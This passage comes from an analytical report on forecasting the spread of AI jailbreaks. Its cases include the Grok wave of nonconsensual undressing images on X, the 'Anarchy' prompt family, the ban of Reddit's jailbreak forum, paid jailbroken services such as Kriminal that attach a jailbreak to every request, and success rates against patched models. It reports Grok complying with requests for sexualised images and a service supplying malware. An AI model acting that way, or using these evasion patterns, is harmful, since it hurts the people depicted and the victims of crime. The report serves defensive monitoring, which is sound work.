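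Grok often complied when people simply asked it to undress someone in a photo, so many of the requests were not jailbreaks. The case is still useful for comparison because outsiders could observe both the requests and the results. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that someone who wanted such an image previously had to find a suitable tool, upload a photo, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere else, whereas on X they could do all of this with a single public reply.

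In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the user was responding to someone else's post. Each request could therefore also show the idea to everyone reading the thread. In the terms of the growth models, each use of Grok was also a share that could lead to more shares, whereas other users can't see a jailbreak used in a private chat.

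### How fast the requests to Grok grew

Months earlier, in May 2025, Newcombe reported in Gizmodo that dozens of users appeared to be asking Grok to undress women in photos. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* reports that Grok began refusing such requests after the news site 404 Media covered them.

The second wave followed the launch of new image-editing features in December. The Indian news site The Quint later used X's search tool to trace how it began. The first recent successful request it found was from 17 December. The number of such requests rose on 27 December, and by 30 December there were hundreds.

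The next day, Musk posted a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest then rose sharply. Using data from an analytics company, they found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many.

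Other researchers counted sexualised images directly. According to Indicator, the detection company Copyleaks conservatively estimated about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the stream it observed. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour on 5–6 January. The other top five websites for such content averaged 79 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates three million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

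| Period | What the researchers counted | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | All images posted by Grok | 35,000 | Conger and colleagues |
| 31 December | Nonconsensual sexualised images in one observed stream | 1,400 | Indicator |
| 31 December – 8 January | All images posted by Grok | 490,000 | Conger and colleagues |
| 31 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of women, at least | 200,000 | Conger and colleagues |
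| 29 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 270,000 | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
| 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 161,000 | The Star |

The rows are based on different definitions and samples, so they do not form a growth curve. For example, Copyleaks counted only nonconsensual images in part of the stream, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate included images of anyone in swimwear. The two counts of all images are the best evidence of growth because they were made with the same method. The earlier count also sets a minimum for the rise in sexualised images. Even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised, the 1.8 million or more sexualised images from the next nine days would be almost six times as many.

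### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

A monitor who searched every day for public requests to undress people could have noticed the early rise from 27 December, four days before Musk's posts. The total number of images would have given little warning, because the hundreds of requests that The Quint found by 30 December were a small part of Grok's output, which averaged about 35,000 images a day.

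Such a monitor would have had good reason to predict further growth, but probably not as much as followed. Musk's posts brought in outside attention, which appears in the growth models as a jump in the background rate and cannot be predicted from earlier shares. Nine-day totals cannot separate the later growth caused by his posts from the growth caused by people copying each other.

Outside researchers responded quickly once the wave was under way. Bouchaud collected data on 2 January, six days before X limited image generation to paying users. In a sample of 20,000 images posted from 25 December to 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal clothing. This established that the problem was widespread, but Bouchaud reported one figure for the whole period, so readers could not tell how fast it was growing. Daily figures from the same sample would have been more useful for a forecast.

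The two waves also show that forecasters can tell little from a request's content about whether it will spread. People asked for much the same thing in May and in December. The May wave involved dozens of visible users and ended in refusals, while the December wave produced millions of images.

Researchers studied the Grok case because it spread very widely, so it cannot show how often misuse with similar early growth fades. Measuring that would require recording every new kind of misuse on X from its first appearance, including those that soon disappeared.

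### Counting misuse after the peak

Conger and colleagues report that X's limits of 8 January greatly reduced the number of images. The following week, the company said that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Fontana and colleagues then measured what remained, using a method that a monitor could copy. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, ten accounts visited the public page of Grok's replies at random times each day and saved the latest conversations, about 60,000 a day. The sampling stayed the same, so figures from different days are comparable.

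The researchers collected two million conversations, of which about 50,000 contained an image from Grok that they could still retrieve. An open-source model flagged 2,643 of these conversations as containing nonconsensual sexualised images. After human checks, the researchers estimated that the true number was about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations with images, so the model's count was about three quarters too high. They could not classify another 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, perhaps because users or X had deleted them.

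The 3% is far below the January shares, but the definitions differ too much to calculate the size of the fall. Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. They found such cases throughout the five weeks, so the limits had not ended the practice.

Their sample also covers only public conversations. In January, the restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still generate sexual images in private. A lower count on X could therefore mean that people had stopped or had moved to the app or website, where outsiders could not count them.

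## Private channels, faked popularity, bans and paid access

Most cascade forecasts assume that the forecaster can see all the shares, or a random sample of them, and that people share in the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Both assumptions can fail for jailbreaks, because people who share them may hide a prompt to keep it working or inflate its popularity because they have something to sell.

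### What a public monitor would have seen of "Anarchy"

Shen and colleagues first saw the prompt family "Anarchy" on Discord on 3 April 2023. It reached a prompt website 109 days later, on about 21 July, and Reddit after 142 days, on about 23 August. Someone monitoring only Reddit would therefore have missed its first four months of circulation. By the last sighting on 9 September, 159 days after the first, 22 accounts had shared prompts from the family.

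| Places watched | First sighting | Days visible, out of 159 | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 23 August | 17 | A new prompt that disappears within three weeks |
| Reddit and prompt websites | 21 July | 50 | A new prompt that lasts about seven weeks |
| Reddit, websites and the Discord servers | 3 April | 159 | An established prompt that stays on one platform until July |

Someone monitoring only Reddit would have missed the first 89% of the family's life and mistaken its last weeks for its beginning. A 28-day forecast made on 24 August would have come due after the last sighting. If they had predicted that the prompt would soon fade, they would have seemed correct, and they would have recorded one of the year's 11 large families as one that failed to spread.

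Access to the Discord servers would have solved only part of the problem. A monitor who read the first posts in April and predicted that the prompt would reach another platform within 28 or even 90 days would have been wrong. The prompt spread late because users asked for the prompts to be kept private, and no measurement of early speed would show how long people will honour such requests. The requests were a better clue to the prompt's value than its early speed.

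This is only one family, and its dates are uncertain. Shen's team collected Discord posts only from the prompt channels of six servers, so "Anarchy" may have been circulating elsewhere before April. The search could also have missed copies in Reddit comments. The researchers inferred from the comments that the delay "may be intentional", and they report that families from Discord generally took longer to reach other platforms. They could study "Anarchy" because they had joined a server where people shared it. Prompts that stay on servers no researcher has joined don't appear in any dataset, so nobody knows how common they are.

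### Why success gives people a reason to hide

By the time of the jailbreak prompt DAN 5.0, some Reddit users were already convinced that OpenAI was watching their forum and patching jailbreaks as they rose to the top, according to Garbage Day's newsletter article *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT*. The article offers no evidence that they were right, but the belief alone is enough to change what people post.

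People have the most reason to keep private the jailbreaks a monitor cares about. Posting a reliable prompt may stop it working, which is not a concern for someone whose prompt has already stopped. If enough people reason this way, the prompts that spread openly will be worse on average than those that don't, and a forecaster trained on public posts will learn mainly from prompts whose owners did not mind losing them. Publishing the forecasts could make this worse, because users would learn which signs attract attention.

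Penalties also put pressure on people who share jailbreaks. PiunikaWeb reports that X rewrote its terms of service, effective 15 January 2026, to forbid jailbreaking, and that users who break the rule could lose their accounts. Even before these changes, people shared jailbreaks most readily on Discord. In the 2023 data, Discord accounts that posted jailbreaks averaged 2.6 each, while those that posted ordinary prompts averaged 2.2. Shen and colleagues think the platform's closed nature may explain the difference.

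Security companies have access to some closed online spaces. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied how cybercriminals talk about AI, using more than 160 forum conversations that a commercial threat-intelligence platform had collected over seven months. That is about 23 a month, which is enough to learn what people think of a tool but far too few to measure how fast any one jailbreak is spreading.

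### What Reddit's ban removed

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak on 18 December 2025. WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* confirms the ban and reports that the forum had more than 200,000 followers; PiunikaWeb gives 229,000. WIRED had asked Reddit about posts in which a user requested a sexualised deepfake of a woman and another user supplied one. Reddit removed both posts and banned the forum under its rule against breaking the site. Neither report establishes which posts led to the ban. According to PiunikaWeb, members had no warning.

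When the largest public jailbreak forum was banned, the number of new posts a monitor could see there fell to zero overnight. That drop does not mean the jailbreaks stopped spreading. Prompts that members had already copied still existed, and the ban did not change the models those prompts worked on.

The ban can make a forecasting dataset understate how often prompts spread. With a 28-day horizon, every prompt posted after 20 November had less than the full period to reach a second online community. Suppose a monitor was following 100 prompts on the forum. Of the 60 posted by 20 November, six reached a second community within 28 days. Of the 40 posted later, one had done so by the day of the ban. If the monitor counts the other 39 as failures, the base rate is 7%, compared with 10% for the 60 prompts with a complete record.

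Statisticians call such records censored, and they have standard methods for using the data up to the point where a record breaks off. These methods assume that the break is unrelated to what would have happened next. A ban violates that assumption because it also scatters the people who were doing the sharing. If members of one forum move to five smaller places and take a favourite prompt with them, the number of online communities it has reached rises from one to six. That count would show the prompt spreading widely, even though it may have fewer readers than before.

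PiunikaWeb reported on the day of the ban that displaced users were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. URLert, a service that assesses websites, lists one such site, a jailbreak forum that uses the banned forum's name and runs on Lemmy, open-source software that lets anyone host a Reddit-like site. Its domain was registered on 20 December, two days after the ban. URLert describes the forum's traffic as low and ranks it at about 1.8 million among the world's sites.

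This shows that at least one replacement appeared quickly, but not whether the same people run it or how many of the 229,000 members ever visited. Most of them may have gone to Discord or lost interest. To tell which happened, a monitor would need to have saved the forum's prompts before the ban and then searched for the same wording elsewhere.

### Gaps on platforms that stay open

Even forums that stay public lose posts, because users delete them or moderators remove them. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users react to new AI models, began with 849,603 posts from 20 forums about AI, dated between October 2022 and December 2025. The researchers left out about 181,000 of them, more than one in five, because they had been deleted or removed. That is reasonable in a study of opinion, but in a study of jailbreaks the removed posts probably include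 many of those that attracted attention.

Outsiders are also losing the tools they used to collect posts. Reddit announced that it would end, on 13 November 2026, its RSS feeds, which deliver new posts automatically, and, in March 2027, its public data interface. Constantin (2026), in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*, reports that Reddit blames large-scale scraping and offers no replacement feed to people who don't moderate the forum they follow. More than 14,000 apps and bots have registered to move to Reddit's own developer platform, so some automated access will continue on Reddit's terms.

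Early forecasts need frequent readings. Dogan and colleagues checked each meme every five minutes through the interface that is now closing. A researcher who downloads an archive months later may get a post's final score but not the earlier changes in score that forecasts depend on.

### Access for sale

A jailbreak can also gain users without anyone sharing it. Between July and September 2026, security researchers described three cases in which sellers offered the results of jailbroken or unrestricted models for sale.

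The earliest case began as ordinary sharing. The Russian-language report *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026) follows a seller called Trim, who joined a cybercrime forum on 13 March and posted a tutorial on getting round Claude's safeguards. By 21 June, Trim was presenting a finished platform that used Claude and another model to look for security flaws in websites. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for business partners.

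Until June, a monitor could have followed the tutorial in the usual way, by counting copies and replies. After that, the count would no longer have measured how widely the method was used, because a customer of the platform enters a website's address and receives a report without needing to read or repost the tutorial.

Kriminal is a chatbot marketed to criminals. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, published in August by the security company ThreatDown, found that Kriminal has no model of its own. Its operators rent access to commercial models, mainly Grok, attach a jailbreak to every customer's request and sell the answers. Both the site's code and the chatbot's replies pointed to Grok. The code also lists Claude, but Todd notes in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that nothing else confirms that Kriminal uses it.

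| Service | What customers buy | Model behind it | Advertised price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim's platform | Automated searches for flaws in websites | Claude and GLM-5 | Free for the first 50 testers |
| Kriminal | A chatbot, with extra tools for fraud and hacking | Mainly Grok | Free tier, then $12.99 to $99 a month |
| Luciferus | A chatbot without safeguards | Possibly Qwen | $35 to $75 a month on a forum, $22 to $47.14 on its website |

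Kriminal's site claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Nobody has verified these figures, and a seller has a motive to inflate them. Even if they are accurate, the business is small. Each user would have sent about eight messages on average, and 92 customers on the cheapest paid plan could send all 18,400 in a month by using their full allowance of about 200 each.

In the growth models, the prompt behind such a service has a branching factor of zero, because each new customer increases use of the jailbreak without creating another copy of the prompt. Customers find the service through advertising, search engines and word of mouth. A forecaster would find the prompt in only one place, if at all, and would rank it among the jailbreaks that failed to spread.

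Kriminal's business is easier to observe than its jailbreak prompt. It has a public price list and appears in Google's results, so a monitor could record its prices, its claimed user numbers and how often people recommend it. ThreatDown notes that the companies supplying it each see only their own part, such as the hosting or the payments. The AI company sees the most, because it receives the same jailbreak text with every request. Thousands of requests with identical passages should stand out, unless the operators keep changing the wording or spread the traffic over many accounts.

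Luciferus, an AI service advertised on the hacking forum Exploit, may not involve a jailbreak. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that the security company Sophos found the advertisement on 24 August. It offered Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller claims to have built a model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not confirm this and thinks, with low confidence, that the service runs on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. When Sophos asked the cheapest version for a piece of malware, it supplied code, which the researchers did not run.

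Luciferus has no safeguards to get round, so an AI company cannot stop it with a patch. People can also skip the subscription and run an unrestricted model on their own computers, where no company can see their prompts or suspend their accounts. ThreatDown counted more than 22 million downloads of such models in one 30-day period. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use these models, since one person or automated system can download a model many times, but even a small fraction of 22 million would exceed the membership of any jailbreak forum.

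These alternatives weaken the link between the spread of jailbreaks and the harm that a monitor wants to prevent. If criminals switch to unrestricted models, activity on jailbreak forums could fall while misuse rises, so even accurate forecasts of which jailbreaks will spread could give a misleading picture of the danger.

### When the news spreads and the technique does not

Paid access increases use without visible sharing. Talk about a jailbreak can also spread further than the jailbreak itself. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), a June note from the security company ZeroFox, describes continuing discussion of alleged jailbreaks on closed forums, including some for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. One user of the forum Exploit asked whether anyone had tested a jailbreak yet. A program that counts mentions would count that question, although it shows only that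 the user had heard of the jailbreak and did not know whether it worked.

The gap is widest when someone announces a universal jailbreak but withholds the prompt, perhaps to give the AI company time to fix it. Thousands of people may repost the announcement in a large, fast cascade, but none of them can use the jailbreak. A monitor should therefore count copies of the prompt separately from mentions of it. Other people still learn from the announcement that a way past the safeguards exists, which may encourage them to look for it. Any prompts they find would start new cascades, with no common wording to connect them to the original.

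### How far one planted vote can go

Hiding a jailbreak makes it look less popular than it is, while planted up-votes make it look more popular. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured the effect of planted votes on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. They took 101,281 new comments and gave each one in a random subset a single up-vote or down-vote as soon as it appeared. The first person to see a comment with a planted up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than if it had been left alone. The advantage accumulated, and these comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. Planted down-votes had little lasting effect because other users compensated with up-votes.

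The researchers assigned the votes at random, so differences in comment quality cannot explain the difference. The result also fits *Leading the Herd Astray*, in which false popularity rankings became partly true. But the site in the Muchnik experiment did not rank comments by score, so a planted vote could influence readers' opinions without making a comment more visible.

Reddit uses votes to decide what people see. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes two experiments in which researchers voted at random on 93,019 Reddit posts and 128,316 comments, after delays of varying length. An earlier paper on Reddit posts, *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), reports that one random up-vote raised a post's final score on average, and also raised the scores of the most successful posts. One random down-vote lowered the average score. Users in the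 Muchnik experiment had corrected the effect of down-votes, but Reddit users did not, so a rival could suppress a post as well as promote one.

Small numbers of votes matter because only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote, by the 2015 paper's estimate. If readers of a jailbreak post voted at that rate, ten planted votes would equal the genuine votes of 4,000 readers. According to the paper, several artificial votes would probably have a larger effect than one, though it tested only one.

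Early ratings can influence later ones without any manipulation. *When Sheep Shop* (2018) compared beers that had, by chance, received different first ratings on two websites. Where a beer's first rating was very high, it still scored about half a standard deviation higher at its fifth rating than on the site where its first was very low. A site could reduce this effect by hiding each item's ratings until there were ten, so that the first ten people would judge independently. A forecaster would lose access to the earliest votes, but the votes it could see would be better evidence about the item.

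Companies fake engagement on Reddit. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes a 60-day experiment in which a marketing company built four Reddit communities and supplied the engagement itself so that chatbots would cite their content. The communities gained 1,485 subscribers, and AI systems cited them 474 times. Reddit then removed all four, along with their 240 posts, for content manipulation. The company had already described its method in public, so the case doesn't show whether Reddit would have found the fakes on its own.

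No well-known study documents fake votes on jailbreak posts, though Jailbreak Chat's rankings would have been easy to manipulate. Someone who sells access might promote a weak jailbreak as an advertisement, and someone who wants to protect a good jailbreak might promote several bad ones to keep a company's staff busy.

Planted votes attract some real ones, but they are a weaker sign of future growth than genuine votes. A model trained on genuine votes would therefore overestimate the growth of a post with ten fake ones. The error would be larger if the fakes all arrived within an hour, because the burst would raise the model's estimate of the branching factor. Monitors can protect themselves by giving more weight to signals that are harder to fake, such as copies posted by long-established accounts in unrelated online communities. They can also test whether the jailbreak works, which fake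 votes cannot change.

### What statistics can repair

Missing shares are a familiar problem in cascade research, and some versions of it have good solutions. In *Correcting for Missing Data in Information Cascades*, Sadikov, Medina and colleagues (2011) fitted a simple tree-shaped model to the visible part of a cascade to estimate the size and depth of the whole. On data from Twitter and blogs, their estimates remained accurate with 90% of the data missing.

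A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose that a cascade has N posts and that a monitor sees each one with probability q, independently of the others. It will see about qN posts. It can see a link between two posts only if it sees both, which has a probability of q², and a tree of N posts has N − 1 links. The expected numbers are therefore

visible posts = qN and visible links = q²(N − 1).

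For a large cascade, dividing the number of visible links by the number of visible posts gives approximately q, so the monitor can estimate the cascade's full size without knowing in advance how much of it is missing. In a tree of 121 posts where q is 0.3, the monitor would expect to see about 36 posts and 11 links. It would estimate q as 11/36, or about 0.31, and the total as 36 ÷ (11/36), or about 118 posts.

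Jailbreaks don't meet two of this method's conditions. People copy and paste them, so there are no links to count, and q has to be estimated another way. More seriously, the method requires the gaps in the data to be roughly random, and they aren't. Suppose a monitor sees every copy on public forums and none on Discord, and that on average half of all copies are on forums. It would double its counts to correct for this. Now suppose two prompts have 30 copies each, but users share one openly, with 24 copies on forums, and guard the other, with only three there. The monitor would estimate 48 copies of the first and 6 of the second, an eightfold difference, although both have spread equally far. "Anarchy" had no public copies before 21 July, so its estimate for that period would be zero whatever the correction factor.

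A monitor can do better by estimating the visible share separately for each kind of place. If it sees 90% of forum copies and belongs to two of ten known Discord servers of similar size, then 18 copies on forums and three on Discord give an estimate of

18/0.9 + 3/0.2 = 20 + 15 = 35.

The Discord part is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 8, because it is based on three copies. It also assumes that the two servers resemble the other eight. Servers that admit researchers are probably less secretive than those that don't, so the true total is probably higher.

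Another approach borrows from ecologists, who estimate animal populations by marking and releasing some animals, then counting the marked ones in a later catch. If one team finds 40 prompt families, a second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30/12 = 100. The estimate is valid only if being on one list makes a family no more likely to be on the other. Popular public families are easy for both teams to find, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out families visible only inside a closed server.

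An AI company can also look for jailbreaks in its own traffic, which doesn't depend on where people share them. If members of a Discord server were using "Anarchy" on ChatGPT in April 2023, OpenAI was receiving its wording more than three months before it appeared on any public site in the data. A company that searched its traffic for clusters of similar prompts could compare the number of people using each family with the number of public copies. If a family had many users and no public copies, people would be hiding it or a service would be selling it.

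## Rewritten prompts and patched models

People reword jailbreaks as they pass them on, so a forecaster needs a rule for what counts as another copy, as does an AI company that searches its traffic for a prompt family. Companies also change the models that jailbreaks target, so the forecaster has to allow for the chance that a jailbreak will stop working before the forecast comes due. Cascade researchers seldom face the first problem, because a reshared photo stays the same photo, and they can assume that people will still be able to view it at the end of the forecast period.

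### Matching by spelling and by meaning

Shen and colleagues matched prompts by spelling. They turned the number of single-character edits between two prompts into a similarity score from 0 to 1. A common way to do this is

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text).

Two 2,000-character prompts that are 600 edits apart have a similarity of 0.7. The researchers linked prompts that scored above 0.5, a threshold they chose after looking at the distribution of scores. This kept about 4,500 of nearly a million possible links (0.457%). Three other grouping algorithms gave 127, 130 and 140 families instead of 131, so the choice of algorithm had little effect on the count. The threshold could matter more, because it determines which prompts are linked before any algorithm groups them.

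Edit distance works well for small changes but badly for long additions. Replacing a tenth of the words leaves a similarity of roughly 0.9, but adding 1,500 characters to a 1,000-character prompt lowers it to 0.4, even though the new version contains all of the old one. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts grew longer during 2023, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. A prompt that users expand after an update could therefore drop out of its family just when a monitor most needs to follow it.

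Differences in spelling can also split what people treat as one technique into several families. "DAN", the name of the character in the best-known early jailbreak, is among the ten most distinctive terms in four of the 11 large families. A looser grouping rule might have merged some of those four into one very large family.

Gasmi and colleagues matched prompts by meaning. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists, giving 1 if they point in the same direction and values near 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers treated prompts that scored above 0.85 as duplicates. This method can match a translated or thoroughly reworded prompt to the original even if the two share few characters.

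When matching by meaning goes wrong, it usually matches too many prompts. When Shen's team mapped prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks landed close to ordinary prompts for games and stories, since both often ask the chatbot to play a character. A loose threshold could therefore count harmless role-play as copies of a jailbreak. The thresholds for meaning and spelling also apply to different measures, so 0.85 for meaning is not necessarily stricter than 0.5 for spelling.

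### Ten posts as one cascade or five

Suppose a monitor finds ten jailbreak posts that form five pairs in three days. The two posts in each pair are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.9, while posts from different pairs have a similarity of 0.6. The monitor uses the 1/m rule from the Facebook data to forecast whether a family will reach 20 posts within 28 days. After 28 days, there are 30 posts, six descended from each pair.

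| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Families after three days | One, with ten posts | Five, with two posts each |
| Chance of reaching 20 posts | 50% | 10% each |
| Families after 28 days | One, with 30 posts | Five, with six posts each |
| Families that reached 20 posts | 1 of 1 | 0 of 5 |

The loose threshold produces one fast-growing cascade that may well succeed, and does, while the strict threshold produces five unpromising cascades that all fail. Both sets of forecasts look good when checked, so their accuracy cannot show which threshold is right. The choice of threshold also changes the base rate, from one success in one family to none in five.

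The choice of threshold should depend on how the monitor will use the forecast. A strict threshold suits a company whose filter blocks particular wordings, because it needs to know which wording will be common. If the company can train its model to resist the whole technique, a loose threshold is more useful because it treats the 30 posts as one problem. A strict threshold will often split one technique into several families, as the Tensor Trust data showed. A monitor could run every forecast at two thresholds and distrust any whose answer changes.

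### What one update did to old jailbreaks

Shen and colleagues also tested how well jailbreaks worked as OpenAI updated GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. They took five prompts from each of the 11 large families, 55 in all, and a random sample of 129 prompts from the smaller families. The table gives attack success rates on three 2023 versions of the model.

| Version | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Smaller families, average | Smaller families, best prompt |
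|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The prompts remained almost as effective in June as they had been in March. On the November version, 39 of the 55 (70.9%) had a success rate below 10%. When the researchers combined these failed prompts with harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, the model still refused. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The model now answered four times as many forbidden questions without a jailbreak prompt as it did with the average one.

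The researchers then reworded the prompts. Changing 1%, 5% and 10% of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompt from 47.7% to 51.7%, 77.8% and 85.7% respectively. The average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the rewording method, but was still below the 41.6% for asking directly.

A monitor who retests only the original text could conclude that a technique has stopped working when a slightly different version still works. It makes more sense to test several versions and judge the technique by the most effective one. Even then, a few failures are weak evidence that the technique no longer works. If one version in ten works, ten independent tests will all fail 35% of the time, and it takes 29 tests to reduce that risk below 5%.

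Sharing also continued after the update. Five of the 11 large families appeared again after 6 November, two of them as late as 17 and 18 December. The other six had already disappeared. One of these, "Basic", was last seen on 11 October, and the researchers think it may have faded because of earlier patches. People who kept sharing may have been using new versions or other models, or may not have known that their prompts no longer worked. A forecaster therefore needs both the date when a prompt stops working and the date when people stop sharing it.

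### How newer models compare

Most shared prompts fail on later models. Gasmi and colleagues tested their 198 prompts from early 2025, each rewritten in 71 ways, on nine commercial models. Only 2.0% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. The study also reports higher success rates for its risk levels, 11.3% and 16.9%, which are hard to reconcile with these figures. The total number of tests (199,368) is exactly nine times the number used to calculate those higher rates, so they may be the share of attempts that worked on at least one of the nine models.

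The fall from 68.5% to 2.0% overstates the progress, because the 2023 test used prompts from families that had become popular, while many of the 71 rewritings probably weakened the prompts. Another 44.9% of the answers in the 2025 test were neither clear refusals nor full compliance. Newer models were not always safer, since Claude 4 Sonnet complied more often than the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.3%).

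These models are now more than a year old. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that an attack on a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was much weaker after disclosure and further updates but still partly worked. This resembles the result from November 2023. An update can make a technique much less reliable without stopping it completely, so a monitor should record how well a technique works, not just whether it works.

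### Jailbreaks that last a week

The best evidence on how long jailbreaks now last comes from people who use them. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* draws on CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of cybercrime forum and chat posts. The researchers searched it for AI terms and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others.

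Users had early success with jailbreaking but grew frustrated after late 2024, reporting that methods were increasingly hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. In a further sample that ran to July 2026, jailbreaking was still a major concern and the methods had become more elaborate. The researchers take this as evidence that safeguards make jailbreaking difficult enough to limit large-scale misuse, even though determined people get past them.

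These lifetimes are forum users' impressions, and nobody tested the prompts to check them. They may be underestimates, because someone whose jailbreak has worked for months has good reason not to mention it on a public forum. But if a week is roughly right, it is short compared with the times that matter for a forecast.

| Period | Length | Share of a seven-day life |
|---|---|---|
| SEISMIC's longest window mentioned above | 6 hours | 4% |
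| Shorter window for Twitter hashtags | 1 day | 14% |
| Median time for a book on Goodreads to reach five adoptions | 15 days | 2.1 lifetimes |
| Average delay before jailbreaks reached websites in 2023 | 23 days | 3.3 lifetimes |
| Horizon in the Facebook study | 28 days | 4 lifetimes |

A window of a few hours or a day would leave time to act, but only if enough people share the prompt that quickly. People on the cybercrime forums probably don't. Up to December 2025, none of the AI topics the researchers tracked, including jailbreaking, had more than 100 new threads in a month. Their software left many threads unsorted, so the true numbers are higher, but any one prompt would account for only a few of them. The prompt might stop working before a fifth copy appeared.

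The forecast horizons are an even worse fit. If a jailbreak works for a week, most of a 28-day forecast covers a period when people are sharing a prompt that no longer works. A horizon of three to seven days would be closer to what a company needs, but the 2023 field data contain few cases of a prompt reaching another platform that fast.

Some jailbreaks last. Forum users increasingly shared well-established ones for models that people run on their own computers. The developer can release a safer version of such a model, but copies already downloaded don't change. A dataset should record which model each jailbreak targets, because two prompts with the same early growth can differ greatly in how long they last.

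### Whether testing a jailbreak tells more than watching it

A monitor can test a jailbreak on several models as soon as it finds one copy. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied when a jailbreak that works on one model will also work on another. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and tried the resulting 10,329 inputs on 20 models whose internals can be inspected. Each model answered every input ten times. Another model scored the answers from 0 (refusal or useless) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

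The jailbreak's strength on that model is the average of the ten scores. A jailbreak counts as successful if its best answer scores at least 0.5. If three answers score 0.9 and seven score 0, the strength is 0.27, but the jailbreak still counts as successful because someone who keeps trying will get one of the high-scoring answers.

The researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how similar two models are. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represents most similarly inside its network, then compared the two models' lists. The score is the number of prompts that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one. If every pair of lists shared 50 prompts, the similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33.

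A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were similar. Jailbreaks did not transfer weakly between any highly similar pair, though they transferred strongly between some dissimilar pairs. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

Outsiders cannot calculate this similarity for closed models such as ChatGPT, but a company could compare its own models to decide which old jailbreaks to retest on a new one. The measure can miss the effect of patches because Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts so that refusals would not affect the score. If a company added a safeguard that blocked most jailbreaks, the similarity between the old and new versions could stay high.

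Jailbreaks seem to transfer less dependably between different companies' models. Gasmi and colleagues tried 71 ways of rewriting prompts, and only 12 succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one model family.

Even models trained on the same data can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models, each with about a billion parameters, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Some differed only in the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the data. When two models had different seeds for the main stage of training, the same jailbreak template, out of 91 tested, was the most effective on both in 27% of pairs. When only the seed for the later safety training differed, the figure was 67%.

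This affects the ranking of jailbreaks more than their general strength. The most effective tenth of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another training run with the same data. A monitor can expect most strong jailbreaks to remain fairly strong on a closely related model, but cannot assume that last year's top jailbreak will still rank first. The study varied only the randomness in training, so it does not measure the effect of a deliberate patch, and its models were far smaller than commercial ones.

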